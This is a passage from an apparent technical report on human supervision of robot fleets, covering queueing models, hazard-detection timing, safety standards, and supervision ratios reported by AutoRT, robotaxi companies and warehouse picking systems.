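| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

With eight robots, each one spent half its time waiting. The formula without waiting time gives a different answer for every team size because neglect time, which is how long a robot runs unattended, more than doubled as the team grew. People with two robots kept changing the robots' goals and routes, which cut the neglect periods short, while people with eight left the robots alone until they arrived. A project that measures neglect time with one or two robots could therefore underestimate how long robots can run unattended. Adding waiting time to the formula makes its predictions consistent, but they stay below two robots, while people did best with four to six.

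Interaction time barely changed with team size, and people consistently took about 1.7 seconds to select the next robot. Interactions might be expected to take longer in a larger fleet, but these robots were identical, and the notices told people which ones needed attention and why. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), a longer account of the same study, compared people's choices with an estimate of the best possible order and found that they picked the right robot less often as teams grew.

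Crandall and Cummings got better predictions from a simulation that used the full range of measured times instead of averages, along with people's habits in choosing robots. The simulation followed the observed trend but became less accurate when the predicted team size was far from the measured one. They caution that results from simulated robots, which always know exactly where they are, don't carry over to real ones.

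Supervisors may also respond more slowly when they are busy. In another simulation study, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that higher utilization went with longer waits caused by inefficient attention, and that accounting for this made their predictions more accurate. In the queue model, help takes the same time however busy the supervisor is, so its figures for 12 or 15 robots are probably optimistic.

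### Choosing which robot to help first

When several robots need help at once, the order in which the supervisor helps them affects how long they wait. Suppose one arm needs a 10-minute repair and another needs a 1-minute restart. If the supervisor does the repair first, the other arm waits 10 minutes, but if the restart comes first, the arm that needs the repair waits only one. Always taking the shortest job provably maximises the number of jobs finished, so software that directs the supervisor to the quickest job should in theory increase output.

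In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether people can follow such directions without losing efficiency. Participants searched a simulated office building for disaster victims, using robots that drove themselves along set paths and sometimes failed. They watched the robots' cameras and marked victims on a map. They fixed a failed robot by driving it manually to its next waypoint.

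In one experiment, 30 people each managed six robots for 15 minutes under each of three conditions: no alarms, an open queue that showed every failed robot, and a first-come-first-served queue that showed only the robot that had failed earliest. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should have made no difference. The total time people took to respond to failures in a session was 933 seconds with the open queue, 1,120 seconds with the first-come-first-served queue and 1,210 seconds without alarms. Only the difference between the open queue and no alarms was statistically significant. People found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

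Another experiment used eight robots and failures that took different amounts of time to repair. A robot could get stuck, respond to commands two or three seconds late, lose its camera image or disappear from the map. Ten people had tried the repairs beforehand so that the researchers could rank the repairs by duration. Restoring a lost map position took longest. Thirty new participants then used an open queue, a queue that displayed only the shortest repair, and a first-come-first-served queue.

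| Average per session | Open queue | Shortest job first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Shortest job first got no more failures fixed than an open queue, where people chose which robot to help, although it should have been the best method. It led to about one more fixed failure per session than first come, first served, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with the open queue missed the most victims and reported more frustration, probably because checking and choosing robots took attention away from the cameras. The total number of victims found didn't differ between the methods.

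Lewis and colleagues suggest two reasons why directed attention did worse than predicted. The first is that people switch tasks less efficiently when they don't choose the next task themselves. The software could send them to a robot in a distant part of the building. Because it showed only one alarm, they had to work out the situation again each time by matching the robot to its camera picture and its place on the map. The second is that people may have disagreed with the software's choices and used it less than they could have. The mathematical result for shortest job first also assumes that switching takes no time and that the person handling the queue has no other work, and neither was true here.

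A supervisor of learning robots also has other work, such as recording demonstrations and watching for danger. A display that lists every waiting robot with its estimated repair time would make quick repairs easy to find and still let the supervisor choose which robot to help. Lewis and colleagues didn't test such a display, but their results give little reason to hide the rest of the queue.

### Spare capacity

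A supervisor with spare time can respond sooner and may also improve the work of robots that haven't stopped. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) reports an experiment that looked for this benefit. In it, 48 people, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs, searched for explosives with simulated robots. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings, and others also had eight that swept for mines outdoors.

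People in pairs each kept over 35% fewer robots active than people working alone. In the version with mines, they answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues conclude that fan-out can fall without hurting performance, but the evidence is weak. People working alone found 5 bombs on average, against 3.6 per person in pairs. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study had too few participants to rule out a real loss. Mines found per person fell from 28 to about 15, which the researchers attribute to the remaining mines being harder to find.

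They then simulated a supervisor who could manage at most ten robots. Each robot's performance rose steadily while the supervisor helped it and fell steadily afterwards. Total performance peaked at five robots, or 50% spare capacity, because the supervisor could return to each robot before its performance fell far. Whetten and colleagues warn that the best amount of spare capacity depends on the model's assumptions. The 50% figure doesn't apply to an arm that works normally until its gripper jams, since visiting it early gains nothing. With robots like that, spare capacity helps by shortening the queue.

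Waits also get shorter when supervisors share a queue. In the earlier example, five robots shared one supervisor and waited an average of 28 seconds for help. With two supervisors who each look after their own five robots, the average wait is the same, but if either can answer calls from all ten, it drops to about 10 seconds. The supervision ratio is still five robots per person, and each supervisor is still busy about 45% of the time. This assumes that both can reach every robot equally fast and lose no time deciding who goes.

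### An estimate for ten learning robots

The robots in *Reverse to Advance* signal a failed reset by pausing and returning the arm to its home position. Qiao and colleagues estimate that one operator supervising ten such robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, assuming that all ten collect data at once and behave exactly like the one robot they measured. They did not test a ten-robot fleet, and their averages don't show the longest time a robot might wait for help.

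In the queue model, at the highest estimate of 30.8%, about 27% of calls would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot. The average wait would be about a third as long as a typical recovery. If recoveries are as short as the measurements imply, ten robots would cause little waiting.

The recovery times look too short, however. In the disk task, which has the lowest estimated load, the automatic reset succeeded in 80% of cycles. If a fifth of the 60 collection episodes ended in a failed reset, the operator made 12 recoveries in a total of 21 seconds, less than two seconds each. The brush task had the same success rate and a total of 23 seconds. Someone covering ten robots would also need time to notice each call and walk over. If each recovery took 20 seconds, the disk task would have almost the same ratio of help time to running time as the earlier queue example, and ten robots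 would keep the operator busy about 77% of the time instead of 8.5%.

The queue model also assumes that robots fail independently, and a fault shared by the whole fleet would break that assumption.

Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the robots so that some collect data while others wait for their policies to be updated. Alerts would then queue, and only the robot that needs help would pause. Collection took 17 to 41 minutes per task and training took 10 to 11 hours, which leaves ample time to stagger collection. But a robot waiting for training isn't producing data either, and they haven't measured how much staggering would reduce peaks in alerts. Measuring this would require running several robots together and logging when each one stopped, when the operator began helping it and when it resumed.

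## Noticing a hazard and stopping the robot in time

A hazard the robot doesn't report is more dangerous than one it calls for help with, because the robot keeps moving and the supervisor has to notice the problem without an alert. For example, an arm that nudges a glass towards the edge of its table may record only a normal attempt at its task.

### The safety condition

Time to harm is the time between the first visible sign of a hazard and the injury or damage. The supervisor prevents the harm only if five steps fit inside it:

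time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + robot's stopping time < time to harm

Suppose the glass will fall 10 seconds after the arm first touches it. The supervisor looks over after 3 seconds, takes 1 second to see that the push isn't part of the task, half a second to decide to stop the arm, and 1 second to press a handheld stop button. The arm takes another half second to come to rest. It stops 6 seconds after touching the glass, which stays on the table. If the supervisor had spent the first 8 seconds looking at another arm, then with the same reaction times this one would have stopped at 11 seconds, a second after the glass fell.

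Only the time to notice grows directly with the number of robots. The other four steps take 3 seconds here, so if a hazard develops faster than that, a person can't stop the robot in time, even if they watch only that robot all day.

The equipment can lengthen these steps. With a stop button on each robot, as in AutoRT, a supervisor standing 5 metres away needs about 3.5 seconds to walk to it. A remote supervisor doesn't have to walk but sees the scene through cameras, after a delay. Mutzenich (2022) assumes, in a thesis on remote operators of automated vehicles, that they inevitably have less situation awareness than someone in the vehicle, which makes them slower to understand what is happening.

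### How well people notice when they only watch

Most studies of supervision mix watching with driving, so they can't show how long noticing takes. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) separates the two. Its 24 participants watched three, five, seven or nine simulated self-driving vehicles on a screen, for 15 minutes at each fleet size. When they judged that a vehicle was stuck, they handed it to a separate remote driver.

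People understood the situation best with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they often handed over vehicles that needed no help. The paper's abstract describes nine vehicles as a temporary surge that people could manage without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release on the same study, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance "dropped considerably".

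According to the press release, people took 13 seconds on average to respond. That is longer than the time to harm in the glass example, but the two aren't directly comparable because every event in the experiment was a vehicle that had already stopped, usually for a harmless reason such as a traffic light, and waiting was often the right response. No vehicle was about to hit anything, so the results don't show how often people would catch a moving hazard.

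In the same experiment, people largely followed the vehicle's own assessment of whether it needed help. Each vehicle displayed a message explaining why it had stopped, a timer, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports that people intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle asked for help, and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. The 94% isn't a rate of missed hazards, since most of those stops needed no help. But the vehicle's assessment is missing or wrong when there is a hazard it hasn't reported.

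To test the amber border, Bogg and Birrell sometimes left it out. Without it, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles that did. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to step in (correlation 0.83). A stationary vehicle therefore gives a watcher a clue that grows stronger every second, which an arm moving steadily towards a glass does not.

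Supervisors who have learned to look for stalled robots may also overlook one that is moving quickly towards an accident. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They were more likely to take over after progress had stalled for a while than after a single poor movement, partly because their job was to step in when the robot was failing or progressing too slowly.

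Long shifts can also make hazards harder to notice. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Bogg and Birrell's trials lasted only 15 minutes, and each vehicle produced an event designed to prompt an intervention about every 10 minutes, so someone watching five vehicles saw one about every two minutes. A supervisor of robot arms may wait hours for a real hazard, and nobody has shown that a limit of five to seven holds under those conditions.

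Research on automated cars suggests that people also take longer to understand a situation after being passive for a while. Drivers can grab the wheel quickly, but in road tests they could need 15 seconds or more before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving. Drivers reacted faster on real roads than in simulators and improved over repeated rides, so simulator results may overstate the delay.

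Trust also builds quickly. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Human Factors of Driving Automation* describes the institute's test of how people reacted when an automated car made an evasive manoeuvre. Most participants didn't intervene, although they had only brief experience of the car. That was reasonable because the car was dealing with the problem, but a supervisor with the same trust in a robot arm might also fail to intervene when it is making a mistake.

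### Helping one robot leaves the others unwatched

The monitoring results apply only to a supervisor who does nothing but watch. One who also recovers robots stops watching the rest of the fleet during each recovery. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2003), in *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, found that people who remotely took over self-driving off-road vehicles spent an average of 161 seconds on each intervention. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) uses this figure to calculate how long other vehicles go unwatched. If four vehicles need help one after another, the last waits more than 8 minutes. Nickerson and Skiena caution that one study can't settle the figure and that better controls might shorten it.

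The 161 seconds is the length of the intervention, not a reaction time, but a hazard on another robot can begin and end within it. If another robot starts to drift towards a staircase just as the intervention begins, and reaches it a minute later, the supervisor will still be busy for another 100 seconds.

Nickerson and Skiena suggest having one person watch many vehicles and pass each problem to someone from a pool of drivers, so the watcher never has to look away for long. HELP divides the work similarly, but its floor operator also does resets and can't watch continuously.

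If a project knows in advance where the hazards are, it can also schedule the robots to reach them at different times. Nickerson and Skiena imagined cars that drove themselves except at traffic circles, where a person had to steer. They spaced the cars so that no two were in a circle at once. The fan-out formula then becomes the time for the whole route divided by the time spent in the circles. If the circles take up 30% of the route, the formula gives 3.3 cars per person. In simulations, which counted the time lost by staggering the cars, the figure was 2.8 when the cars took different routes and 2.3 when they shared one. With 70% of the route in circles, the simulated figures fell to 1.2 and 1.1.

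The same scheduling works for robot arms that handle glass during 30% of each attempt. Software could let only one arm at a time start that part while the supervisor watches it. Arms are easier to schedule than cars in traffic, which can't always pause. Scheduling doesn't protect against hazards that nobody predicted.

### A glance model

A model with invented numbers illustrates how the chance of noticing a hazard falls as the fleet grows. One supervisor looks at each robot in turn for 5 seconds, so a round takes 25 seconds with five robots and 50 with ten. A hazard can start on any robot at any moment. Once the supervisor notices it, understanding it, deciding what to do and stopping the robot take 2 seconds in total.

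A hazard that takes 10 seconds to cause harm leaves 8 seconds in which the supervisor must notice it. With five robots, the look at the right one falls within those 8 seconds 8 times out of 25, or 32% of the time. With ten robots, it is 8 out of 50, or 16%. For N robots, looks of G seconds, a time to harm of H and an action time of A, the share caught is

share caught = (H − A) / (N × G), up to a maximum of 100%

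| Time to harm | 2 robots | 5 robots | 10 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 30% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 32% | 16% | 8% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 100% | 56% | 28% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

By this reckoning, a supervisor who must catch every hazard can have one robot if harm takes 10 seconds, five if it takes 30 and 11 if it takes 60. The result depends on several assumptions, and most of them are generous to the supervisor:

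- Each look gives one chance to notice, at the moment it begins. If the supervisor also sees hazards that start during the look, the figures for a 10-second hazard rise to 52% with five robots and 26% with ten.
- The supervisor never overlooks a visible sign. If each look has a 70% chance of revealing it, the share of 60-second hazards caught falls from 100% to about 93% with five robots and 73% with ten.
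- The supervisor keeps to a strict rotation. Someone who picks the next robot at random would miss about 30% of the 60-second hazards with ten robots, because some robots go a long time without a look.
- Acting takes 2 seconds. With the 13 seconds that people took in the Coventry experiment, no 10-second hazard gets caught at all.
- The supervisor does nothing else. In the earlier example of one person with five arms, hands-on work left 10 minutes an hour for watching. At that rate, the share of 10-second hazards caught drops from 32% to roughly 5%.

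Real supervisors also have advantages that the model leaves out. They may notice a sudden movement in their peripheral vision or hear something scrape, and they can look more often at the robots they distrust. These advantages shrink when the robots stand far apart or in separate rooms.

### Three hard cases

In the model, hazards differ only in their time to harm. Real hazards also differ in how easy they are to recognise and in what can stop them. The speeds and distances here are invented.

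| Hazard | Movement | Time to harm | Caught with 5 robots | Caught with 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing near a hand | 5 cm at 10 cm per second | 0.5 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| Arm pushing a glass towards a table edge | 20 cm at 2 cm per second | 10 seconds | 32% | 16% |
| Mobile robot drifting out of its zone | 6 m at 10 cm per second | 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |

A gripper would close on a hand before anyone could react, even with one supervisor per robot. The hand may well belong to the supervisor, who has reached in to put an object back and isn't holding a stop button. The robot therefore has to be too weak to injure the hand, or unable to move while a hand is near.

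The glass is harder to save than its 10 seconds suggest, because pushing it may be what the arm is supposed to do. The supervisor might notice a problem only when the glass is 8 cm from the edge. That leaves 4 seconds, and the share caught in time falls to 8% with five robots and 4% with ten. Limiting the arm's force doesn't help, since a glass slides under a light push. A raised rim on the table, a plastic cup, or a software boundary that keeps the gripper away from the edge is cheap and helps more.

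Slow drift is the hazard that a person watching several robots is best placed to catch, provided that the robots stay in view and the edge of the zone is easy to see, for example because it is marked with tape on the floor. A line-of-sight rule like AutoRT's keeps the robots in view. Software can also stop a robot at the boundary, but this check fails if the robot is drifting because its estimate of its own position is wrong. Faster drift is harder for the person to catch. At 50 cm per second, the robot would leave its zone in 12 seconds, and the supervisor would catch it 40% of the time with five robots and 20% with ten.

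### Protections that don't rely on the supervisor

Engineers build protection against fast hazards into the robot or its surroundings so that the supervisor doesn't have to handle them. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers most of these protections. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition in 2025 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025).

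The new edition also includes the requirements for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Those requirements used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three types of collaboration: hand-guided control, in which a person moves the robot directly; speed and separation monitoring; and power and force limiting. The last two protect people who aren't touching any controls.

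*Fences* keep people out of the robot's reach, so no one has to notice a hazard. Their weakness in robot learning is that someone has to go in for a hard reset each time an object lands where the robot can't reach it. The gate must stop the robot and prevent it from restarting while that person is inside.

*Speed and separation monitoring* uses sensors to track how close people are and slows or stops the robot before they can touch it. The safety condition is the same, but a sensor replaces the supervisor. If someone walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to detect them and 0.3 seconds to stop the arm, they cover 64 cm before it stops. The system must therefore begin to respond when they are at least 64 cm away, plus the distance the arm itself can travel towards them. The sensor checks many times a second, however long it has been running and however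 many robots the site has.

*Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch someone but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. Part 1 now separates very weak robots, called Class I, from all others. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it also specifies a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. Limiting the arm's force doesn't make a sharp object in its gripper safe, which matters for a robot that is learning to pick up whatever it finds.

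An emergency stop shortens the time to act, but the supervisor still has to notice the hazard and press the button. A protective stop doesn't need the supervisor because a sensor triggers it. Designers also have to consider what the robot does after it stops. A gripper that freezes while closed on a hand may keep holding it, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over.

Protections such as a fence and a force limit suit learning robots because engineers can keep them separate from the policy, so they stay the same even if a new policy installed overnight makes different mistakes. They also reveal some hazards that would otherwise go unreported, since a robot that halts at a boundary shows the supervisor that something is wrong. However, they leave more stopped robots in the supervisor's queue.

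The Part 2 clause headings that ISO (2025) lists on stopping, control, safeguards and multi-robot cells include no limit on robots per person. One heading, "span-of-control", refers in machine safety to which machines a control acts on, such as all those that one emergency stop button halts, rather than how many robots a person may supervise. A button that stops every robot saves the supervisor the time needed to find the right one, but it also interrupts the whole fleet. The standard approaches safety through the design of each installation, so a site could meet it and still give one person too many robots to watch.

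Many learning robots also fall outside Part 2. ISO (2025) excludes service robots in places open to the public, household robots, and the movement hazards of arms mounted on mobile platforms, among other uses. Part 2 may therefore give no guidance on the hazard of a wheeled robot drifting out of its zone while it learns to tidy an office, and robots with so little coverage often need the supervisor's attention most.

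### Whether the intervention helps

A supervisor who notices in time can still make things worse. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. They could step in once in each of four missions by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, then continued the simulation from that point and compared the area explored with what the robot would have covered alone.

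The 11 novices' results didn't differ significantly from those of the robot alone (p = 0.13), and some novice interventions reduced the area covered. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants did significantly better than both the novices and the robot alone. But in one of the four missions, the robot alone did better than the participants, because it ran well until near the end and few participants spotted its one mistake.

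Novices also stepped in earlier than the others, usually when the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle, while experienced people gave it time to free itself. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediates' 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings. The analysis also counts the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, a supervisor's confidence seems a poor guide to whether they should be helping robots.

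To test people's corrections more closely, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how quickly any action would lead to success. At each correction, they compared the person's action with the one the robot would have taken. By this estimate, the person's action was better in 51.8% of corrections for the lowest-scoring participant and 69.9% for the highest.

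Their other measures support the same conclusion. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from success than when the person took control. The actions people chose during takeovers needed about 3.2 times as many steps to reach success as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for full demonstrations, so taking over partway through seems harder than doing the whole task. Some of the apparent mistakes may be workable alternatives, such as grasping an object from the other side, that score poorly under the reference policy. The participants also steered with a small hand controller while watching two camera views, and people beside a real robot might do better.

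Both studies measured task progress, not safety. Stopping a robot takes less skill than correcting it, because someone who halts an arm before it reaches a glass doesn't have to know how to finish the task. A novice's habit of stepping in early is an advantage here. A needless stop usually wastes an attempt, while a poor correction can send the robot somewhere worse and teach the policy a bad movement. A project could therefore let everyone on the floor press the stop button and reserve corrections for people whose takeovers it has checked.

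## Supervision ratios that fleets have reported

Published supervision ratios range from one robot per person to about 43, and most of the difference comes from the person's job. Robot-learning projects in which someone on the floor has to prevent harm report one person watching three to twelve robots. The highest figures come from robotaxis (self-driving taxis with no driver on board), whose remote staff respond to queries from the cars but don't keep watch over them.

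### The AutoRT fleet

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, is the best-documented case because Ahn and colleagues published its staffing along with its safety rules. Each person supervised three to five mobile robots, so a group of 20 needed four to seven people. One person could watch up to eight stationary robots.

The mobile robots tended to spread out. Each one drove to a random destination from a map of places with objects, then looked for a task there. People were also using the offices, kitchens and cafeterias as normal. A person supervising five mobile robots had to track five changing locations, while a person supervising eight stationary robots always knew where problems could occur.

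Besides watching the robots, the staff recorded demonstrations, reset scenes, and scattered objects such as plastic toys and soda cans around the rooms, swapping them every day to vary the tasks. In a pilot study, the robot spoke a score after each attempt for how unusual the scene looked, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise the next score. Supervisors set tables askew and turned over recycling bins. This was useful for the data, but it gave them one more thing to attend to.

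Besides the force limit, the emergency-stop buttons and the line-of-sight rule, the project had these safety rules:

- Each robot had to stay inside a set region of the building.
- Staff removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle.
- A person about to record a demonstration checked the proposed task first.

Ahn and colleagues call many of these controls standard practice in robot learning, so other laboratories probably work in similar ways.

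Under the line-of-sight rule, the supervision ratio depends on the layout of the building. One person can't cover robots on two floors, however rarely those robots need help. The rule also doesn't ensure that supervisors pay attention to the robots they can see. Someone driving one robot through a demonstration can have four others in sight and not notice what they are doing.

The glance model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how many hazards a supervisor would catch at AutoRT's ratios. A supervisor who did nothing but watch would catch 53% of 10-second hazards with three robots and 20% with eight. For 30-second hazards, the shares are 100% with three and 70% with eight. Eight stationary robots can still be a reasonable load, because a robot that can't drive has fewer ways to cause harm.

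### Tasks that the filter missed

The language model that proposed AutoRT's tasks followed a written list of rules, which Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. The rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical devices, and prohibited lifting anything heavier than a book. The model then checked its proposals against the rules and the robots' abilities.

In the sample of proposals described earlier, from 64 scenes, this filter missed 14 of the 31 unsuitable tasks and rejected 28 acceptable ones.

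All 14 missed tasks were ones the system chose for a person to demonstrate. The system had been instructed to suggest creative and dexterous tasks for demonstrations, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to this demand for variety. The person about to drive the robot saw each task and rejected it. Tasks for robots running on their own did not get this check.

No task unsuitable for a self-running robot got past the filter in this sample, but 64 scenes are too few to rule out a low error rate. The robots made about 74,000 attempts by themselves over the seven months, so one unsuitable task in 1,000 would have meant about 74. Ahn and colleagues expect a small percentage of unsafe tasks to pass the filter, and they conclude that the system needs some human supervision.

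In a harder test, the filter depended heavily on its written rules. The researchers staged five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people, and told the model to propose tasks for a robot that was taking an office apart. The model proposed 49 tasks, of which 36 were unsuitable. The filter caught 34 of those when its instructions included the full rules, but only four when they described just how to sort tasks.

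Even with a perfect filter, the supervisor would still have to handle hazards that arise during the movement itself. The instruction "Pick up the cup" breaks no rule, but the arm can knock a glass off the table on its way to the cup.

An experienced team chose AutoRT's ratios but did not compare them with others. The main text of the paper gives no count of emergency stops, accidents or near misses. The project therefore does not show how much risk a sixth mobile robot would have added, or whether five was already too many.

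### Other robot-learning fleets

Google had collected robot data autonomously for years before AutoRT, in projects including grasping arms in 2016, the grasping system QT-Opt in 2018, its multi-task successor MT-Opt in 2021 and the RoboCat robot policy in 2023. Ahn and colleagues place all of these in a line of work done mostly in constrained laboratory settings, on tasks such as grasping or picking up and placing objects. These conditions resemble those of AutoRT's stationary robots more than those of its mobile ones, so a supervision ratio from such a laboratory wouldn't be a safe guide for an office.

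In *HELP*, the floor operator watches twelve robots and does the resets, while a teleoperator drives the robots that need it. The floor operator can watch more robots than the eight in AutoRT because a second person does the driving. In the glance model, a person who only watched twelve robots would catch 97% of 60-second hazards but only 13% of 10-second ones. The floor operator would probably catch fewer because of the resets.

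Larger fleets don't necessarily have higher ratios. By the earlier estimate, marking and resetting attempts alone would have limited Yu and colleagues' 96-robot run to about five running robots per person. The staffing figures for Tutor Intelligence's 100-robot site are too incomplete to calculate a ratio.

When a person controls a robot the whole time, as with the home-cleaning robot in San Francisco, the ratio is one robot per person. That person can prevent harm better than someone supervising five robots, though only as far as the cameras let them see.

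### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

Robotaxi companies publish much higher ratios. When a car's software can't confidently determine how to proceed, the car requests help from a remote assistant. According to Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics trade paper, the assistant looks at the sensor data and recordings, talks with the passengers if necessary, and sends the car a recommendation, which the car follows if its software assesses it as safe.

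The clearest company claim comes from the Chinese robotaxi developer WeRide (2026). On an earnings call in March 2026, chief executive Tony Han told investors that the company had gone from 10 vehicles per remote assistant in 2024 to 40. Chief financial officer Jennifer Li said the ratio was 40 at the end of 2025 and cited this as one reason the Chinese fleet had become cheaper to run.

Li credited the fourfold increase to the company's simulation software, which lets engineers prepare the cars for rare situations so they need less help. In its annual results, WeRide (2026) also credited an upgrade to the remote assistance system, which may have made each answer faster. In the fan-out formula, activity time went up and interaction time may have gone down. But a company can also reach 40 by keeping its assistants busier or letting cars wait longer for an answer, so the ratio alone doesn't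 show whether the technology improved.

The executives also didn't say whether the ratio of 40 cars per assistant counts all the cars owned or only those on the road. WeRide has more than 800 robotaxis in China, including test vehicles. If the ratio covers them all, about 20 assistants are on duty.

Other figures from the same call suggest that many of these cars are standing still at any moment. An average car makes 15 trips a day of about 5 kilometres each, or 75 kilometres with passengers. At an assumed 25 kilometres per hour, that takes three hours. If the car also drives empty for three hours, it moves for six hours out of 24, so on average only about ten of an assistant's 40 cars would be moving. On peak days, each car makes around 26 trips, which would increase each assistant's work by about 70% unless the company adds staff.

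Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, has not published a ratio. The often-quoted figure of 43 cars per person comes from the newsletter AV Market Strategist, which divided Waymo's fleet size by its number of staff on duty, according to Elektroniktidningen. Both numbers are Waymo's own. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, as of 17 February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

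The ratio of 43 cars per agent also includes cars that aren't moving. Waymo reports more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If a moving car averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars are moving at a time, or 23 per agent. At 20 miles per hour, the ratio is 17. These speeds are assumptions, but any plausible speed in city traffic gives a ratio well below 43.

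The people are also hard to count, because the 70 include the Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, police and towing and so are not always available to answer the cars' questions. If some of the agents handle only emergencies, the others each serve more than 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines.

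Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per agent per hour. An agent who did nothing but answer requests would have 106 seconds for each ride. If a request takes 30 seconds to answer, the agents could handle at most three or four requests per ride. The true number may be far lower, but nobody outside the company can check it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven declined to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Without that figure, readers can't tell from a supervision ratio how busy the staff are. An assistant supervising forty cars is idle almost 90% of the time if each car needs 10 seconds of help an hour. If each needs 90 seconds, the assistant has no spare time, and cars that need help at the same moment have to queue.

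The companies did disclose signal delays, which are easily mistaken for waiting times. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and an agent in the United States and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad. A car can wait much longer if every agent is busy when its request arrives.

### The same company in different places

Ratios also differ between the places one company serves. In its third-quarter 2025 call, WeRide gave a medium-term goal of 10 vehicles per person for Abu Dhabi, where the regulator had just lifted the requirement for a safety officer in the car. Elektroniktidningen reported only three cars per operator in Saudi Arabia as of spring 2026. The ratio of 40 is therefore WeRide's highest, and a company's newest service may be a better comparison for a project that is just starting to run robots by itself.

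Part of the difference may come from fleet size. A service that runs all day needs someone on duty at all hours, even if it has three cars, so a small fleet can have a low ratio of cars to supervisors regardless of how well the cars drive. Unfamiliar streets and local rules may also matter.

The Saudi figure is second-hand, as is the 20 vehicles per operator that the same article gives for Pony AI, another Chinese robotaxi company. The trade paper took both from the newsletter, which follows the companies' earnings calls. They are weaker evidence than WeRide's 40, which is itself a claim to investors by a company that wants to show falling labour costs. Elektroniktidningen treats the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is, but warns that the companies operate in different places and that their services surely differ in many details.

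### Warehouse arms that ask which parcel to pick

The number of warehouse robots one person can supervise depends on how often the robots need help. Plus One Robotics, an American company, makes software for arms that pick parcels for carriers such as UPS and FedEx. When the software's confidence in its next pick is too low, the arm stops and a remote worker, called a crew chief, looks at the camera image and points out a parcel. Chief executive Erik Nieves told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that an answer usually takes about six seconds. He didn't say how many robots each crew chief supervises.

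The fan-out formula gives an upper limit on how many arms one person could supervise. The arms make more than 25 picks a minute, or about one every 2.4 seconds. If an arm needs help once in 100 picks, it works for 240 seconds between requests. Each request takes six seconds to answer, so the fan-out is 240 divided by six, or 40. If the arm needs help once in 500 picks, the fan-out is 200. These limits ignore queues and the time needed to understand each picture, but they show why a company can add robots quickly once its software improves. Nieves doesn't expect answers to take much less than six seconds, so any increase in fan-out has to come from fewer requests.

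He also expects the questions to continue, because warehouses keep receiving new packages, or old products in new wrapping. He thinks an arm working entirely alone would run into trouble after about two days. The company leaves some corrections out of the training data, because the software shouldn't learn from everything that goes wrong. After a box bursts, for example, an arm might pick up the loose contents one at a time and put them on a conveyor built for parcels.

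When an arm for the carrier DHL picks up two parcels at once, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a bin, and a warehouse employee sorts them out by hand. A ratio of arms per crew chief would leave out this employee, just as Waymo's figure leaves out the people who tow its cars.

### Why a remote-assistance ratio doesn't carry over

The robotaxi and warehouse ratios depend on conditions that a fleet collecting its own training data usually doesn't meet, so they don't show that learning robots could also reach 40 per person with better software.

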